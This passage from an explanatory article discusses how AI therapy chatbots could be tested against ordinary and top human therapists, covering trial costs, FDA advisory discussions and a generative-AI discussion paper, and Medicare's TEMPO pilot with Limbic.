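Universities can provide that independence, and many know how to run trials, but they have trouble running large ones. The Stockholm trial stopped at little more than half its planned size. A trial with 60 selected and 60 ordinary therapists, each giving 20 patients 12 sessions, requires 28,800 hours of therapy. At an assumed $150 an hour, the therapy alone would cost $4.3 million, not counting the interviewers. University researchers also depend on developers for access to a frozen version of the AI. At the FDA meeting, two speakers from MIT asked the agency to require companies to give outside researchers a way to test their models.

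A health service that measures outcomes at every session, as NHS Talking Therapies does, is best placed to find the therapists. But the service that James and colleagues studied had 126 therapists over four and a half years, and only 35 of them treated at least ten patients in each of three 18-month periods. To find 600 therapists who met that threshold, researchers would need about 17 services of the same size.

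Rankings can also go out of date. During those years the service increased supervision from two hours a month to an hour every week, which may have helped some therapists more than others. Therapists also have to agree to take part. A therapist who learns that she ranks in the top tenth may be happy to, but her colleagues may be less pleased that a ranking exists, and some may not want to help show that a machine could replace them.

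A health service wants to treat more people with the money it has. For that, it mainly needs to know whether an AI is safe and good enough, which a trial against ordinary therapists would show. A comparison with the best therapists matters more if the service wants to decide which patients should still see a human therapist.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA can demand data that no university could obtain. But it judges whether a product is safe and effective for its stated use, and a product can meet that standard without being compared with a therapist.

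At the November 2025 meeting, for example, the advisers discussed an imaginary AI therapist that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. The example patient had consistently refused therapy. For such a patient the alternative is no therapy, so an AI could be worth prescribing even if an average therapist would do better. The advisers thought waiting lists might not be ideal controls. For a version sold without a prescription, they wanted high-quality trials run by independent investigators over a substantial period. They might also want evidence that the AI works as well alone as it does with human involvement, which would mean comparing two ways of using the same AI.

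Public Citizen, a consumer group, went further and asked for at least two randomised trials of any therapy chatbot. Its newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills, says these might compare the chatbot with licensed professionals or drug treatment. Such trials would be a large improvement on most existing ones, although licensed professionals vary in quality. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at the AI company Slingshot, argued at the meeting that well-designed wellness products carry little risk and shouldn't face overly prescriptive new rules. But whether a product counts as wellness or treatment depends largely on what the company says it is for. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT currently fall outside the FDA's rules.

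In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the FDA's main proposal as a competency-based approach, modelled on how doctors train and qualify. An AI would first take standard tests of knowledge and safety. The developer would then confirm its performance in a more clinical setting, for example by having clinicians judge its answers, running it on past patients' data, or having it treat new patients in a prospective study.

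Past data can work well for testing software that reads X-rays, because the image stays the same whichever program reads it. In therapy, what the patient says next depends on what the therapist has just said, so old transcripts can't show how a patient would have responded to the AI. Clinicians' scores for sessions are only weakly related to whether patients recover. Of the methods in the paper, only a prospective study could measure recovery. An AI therapist that passed only the other tests would be in roughly the same position as a newly qualified therapist, who has shown competence but not that patients recover.

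The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product's release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The trade makes sense for rare harms, which no trial before release could detect. It makes less sense for effectiveness, because after release there is usually no randomised comparison group, and most depressed people improve somewhat whatever they do.

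None of this is policy yet. The FDA collected comments until 19 October and received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). In September, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Separate guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments was still being developed.

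### The Medicare pilot

Limbic's AI therapist is already reaching patients with the FDA's permission. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lets selected companies offer unauthorised products under clinicians' supervision while they collect data on outcomes. The FDA expects companies to use the data when they later apply for authorisation. Limbic, one of the first four companies selected, provides 20-minute sessions of CBT with its AI by telephone to people with depression or anxiety who are on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people.

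Payment comes through ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare programme. Cooley's *Will TEMPO Accelerate Your Market ACCESS and Reimbursement?* (2025) explains that the programme pays according to whether patients reach set health goals, not how many services they receive. This is a better incentive than paying for time spent in an app, but a company can still earn more by enrolling people who are close to the goal or likely to recover anyway.

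The pilot could produce excellent data on dropout, safety and how older patients use a telephone therapist. It will be much less informative about effectiveness. The FDA suggests that companies propose performance goals for patients' outcomes, but patients can reach a fixed goal through natural recovery, and neither the FDA's description nor Fierce Healthcare's report mentions a comparison with human therapists. Outsiders also can't judge how strong the case for admitting Limbic was. *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, points out that the public record doesn't show exactly what evidence the FDA reviewed.

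Medicare could turn the pilot into a real test by randomly assigning consenting patients to the AI or a therapist. It would have to pay the therapists separately, since Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, says ACCESS pays so little that companies need technology to deliver care within its rates. The therapists would be ordinary at first, but if Medicare recorded who treated each patient and how the patient did, it would gradually collect the results needed to find the best.
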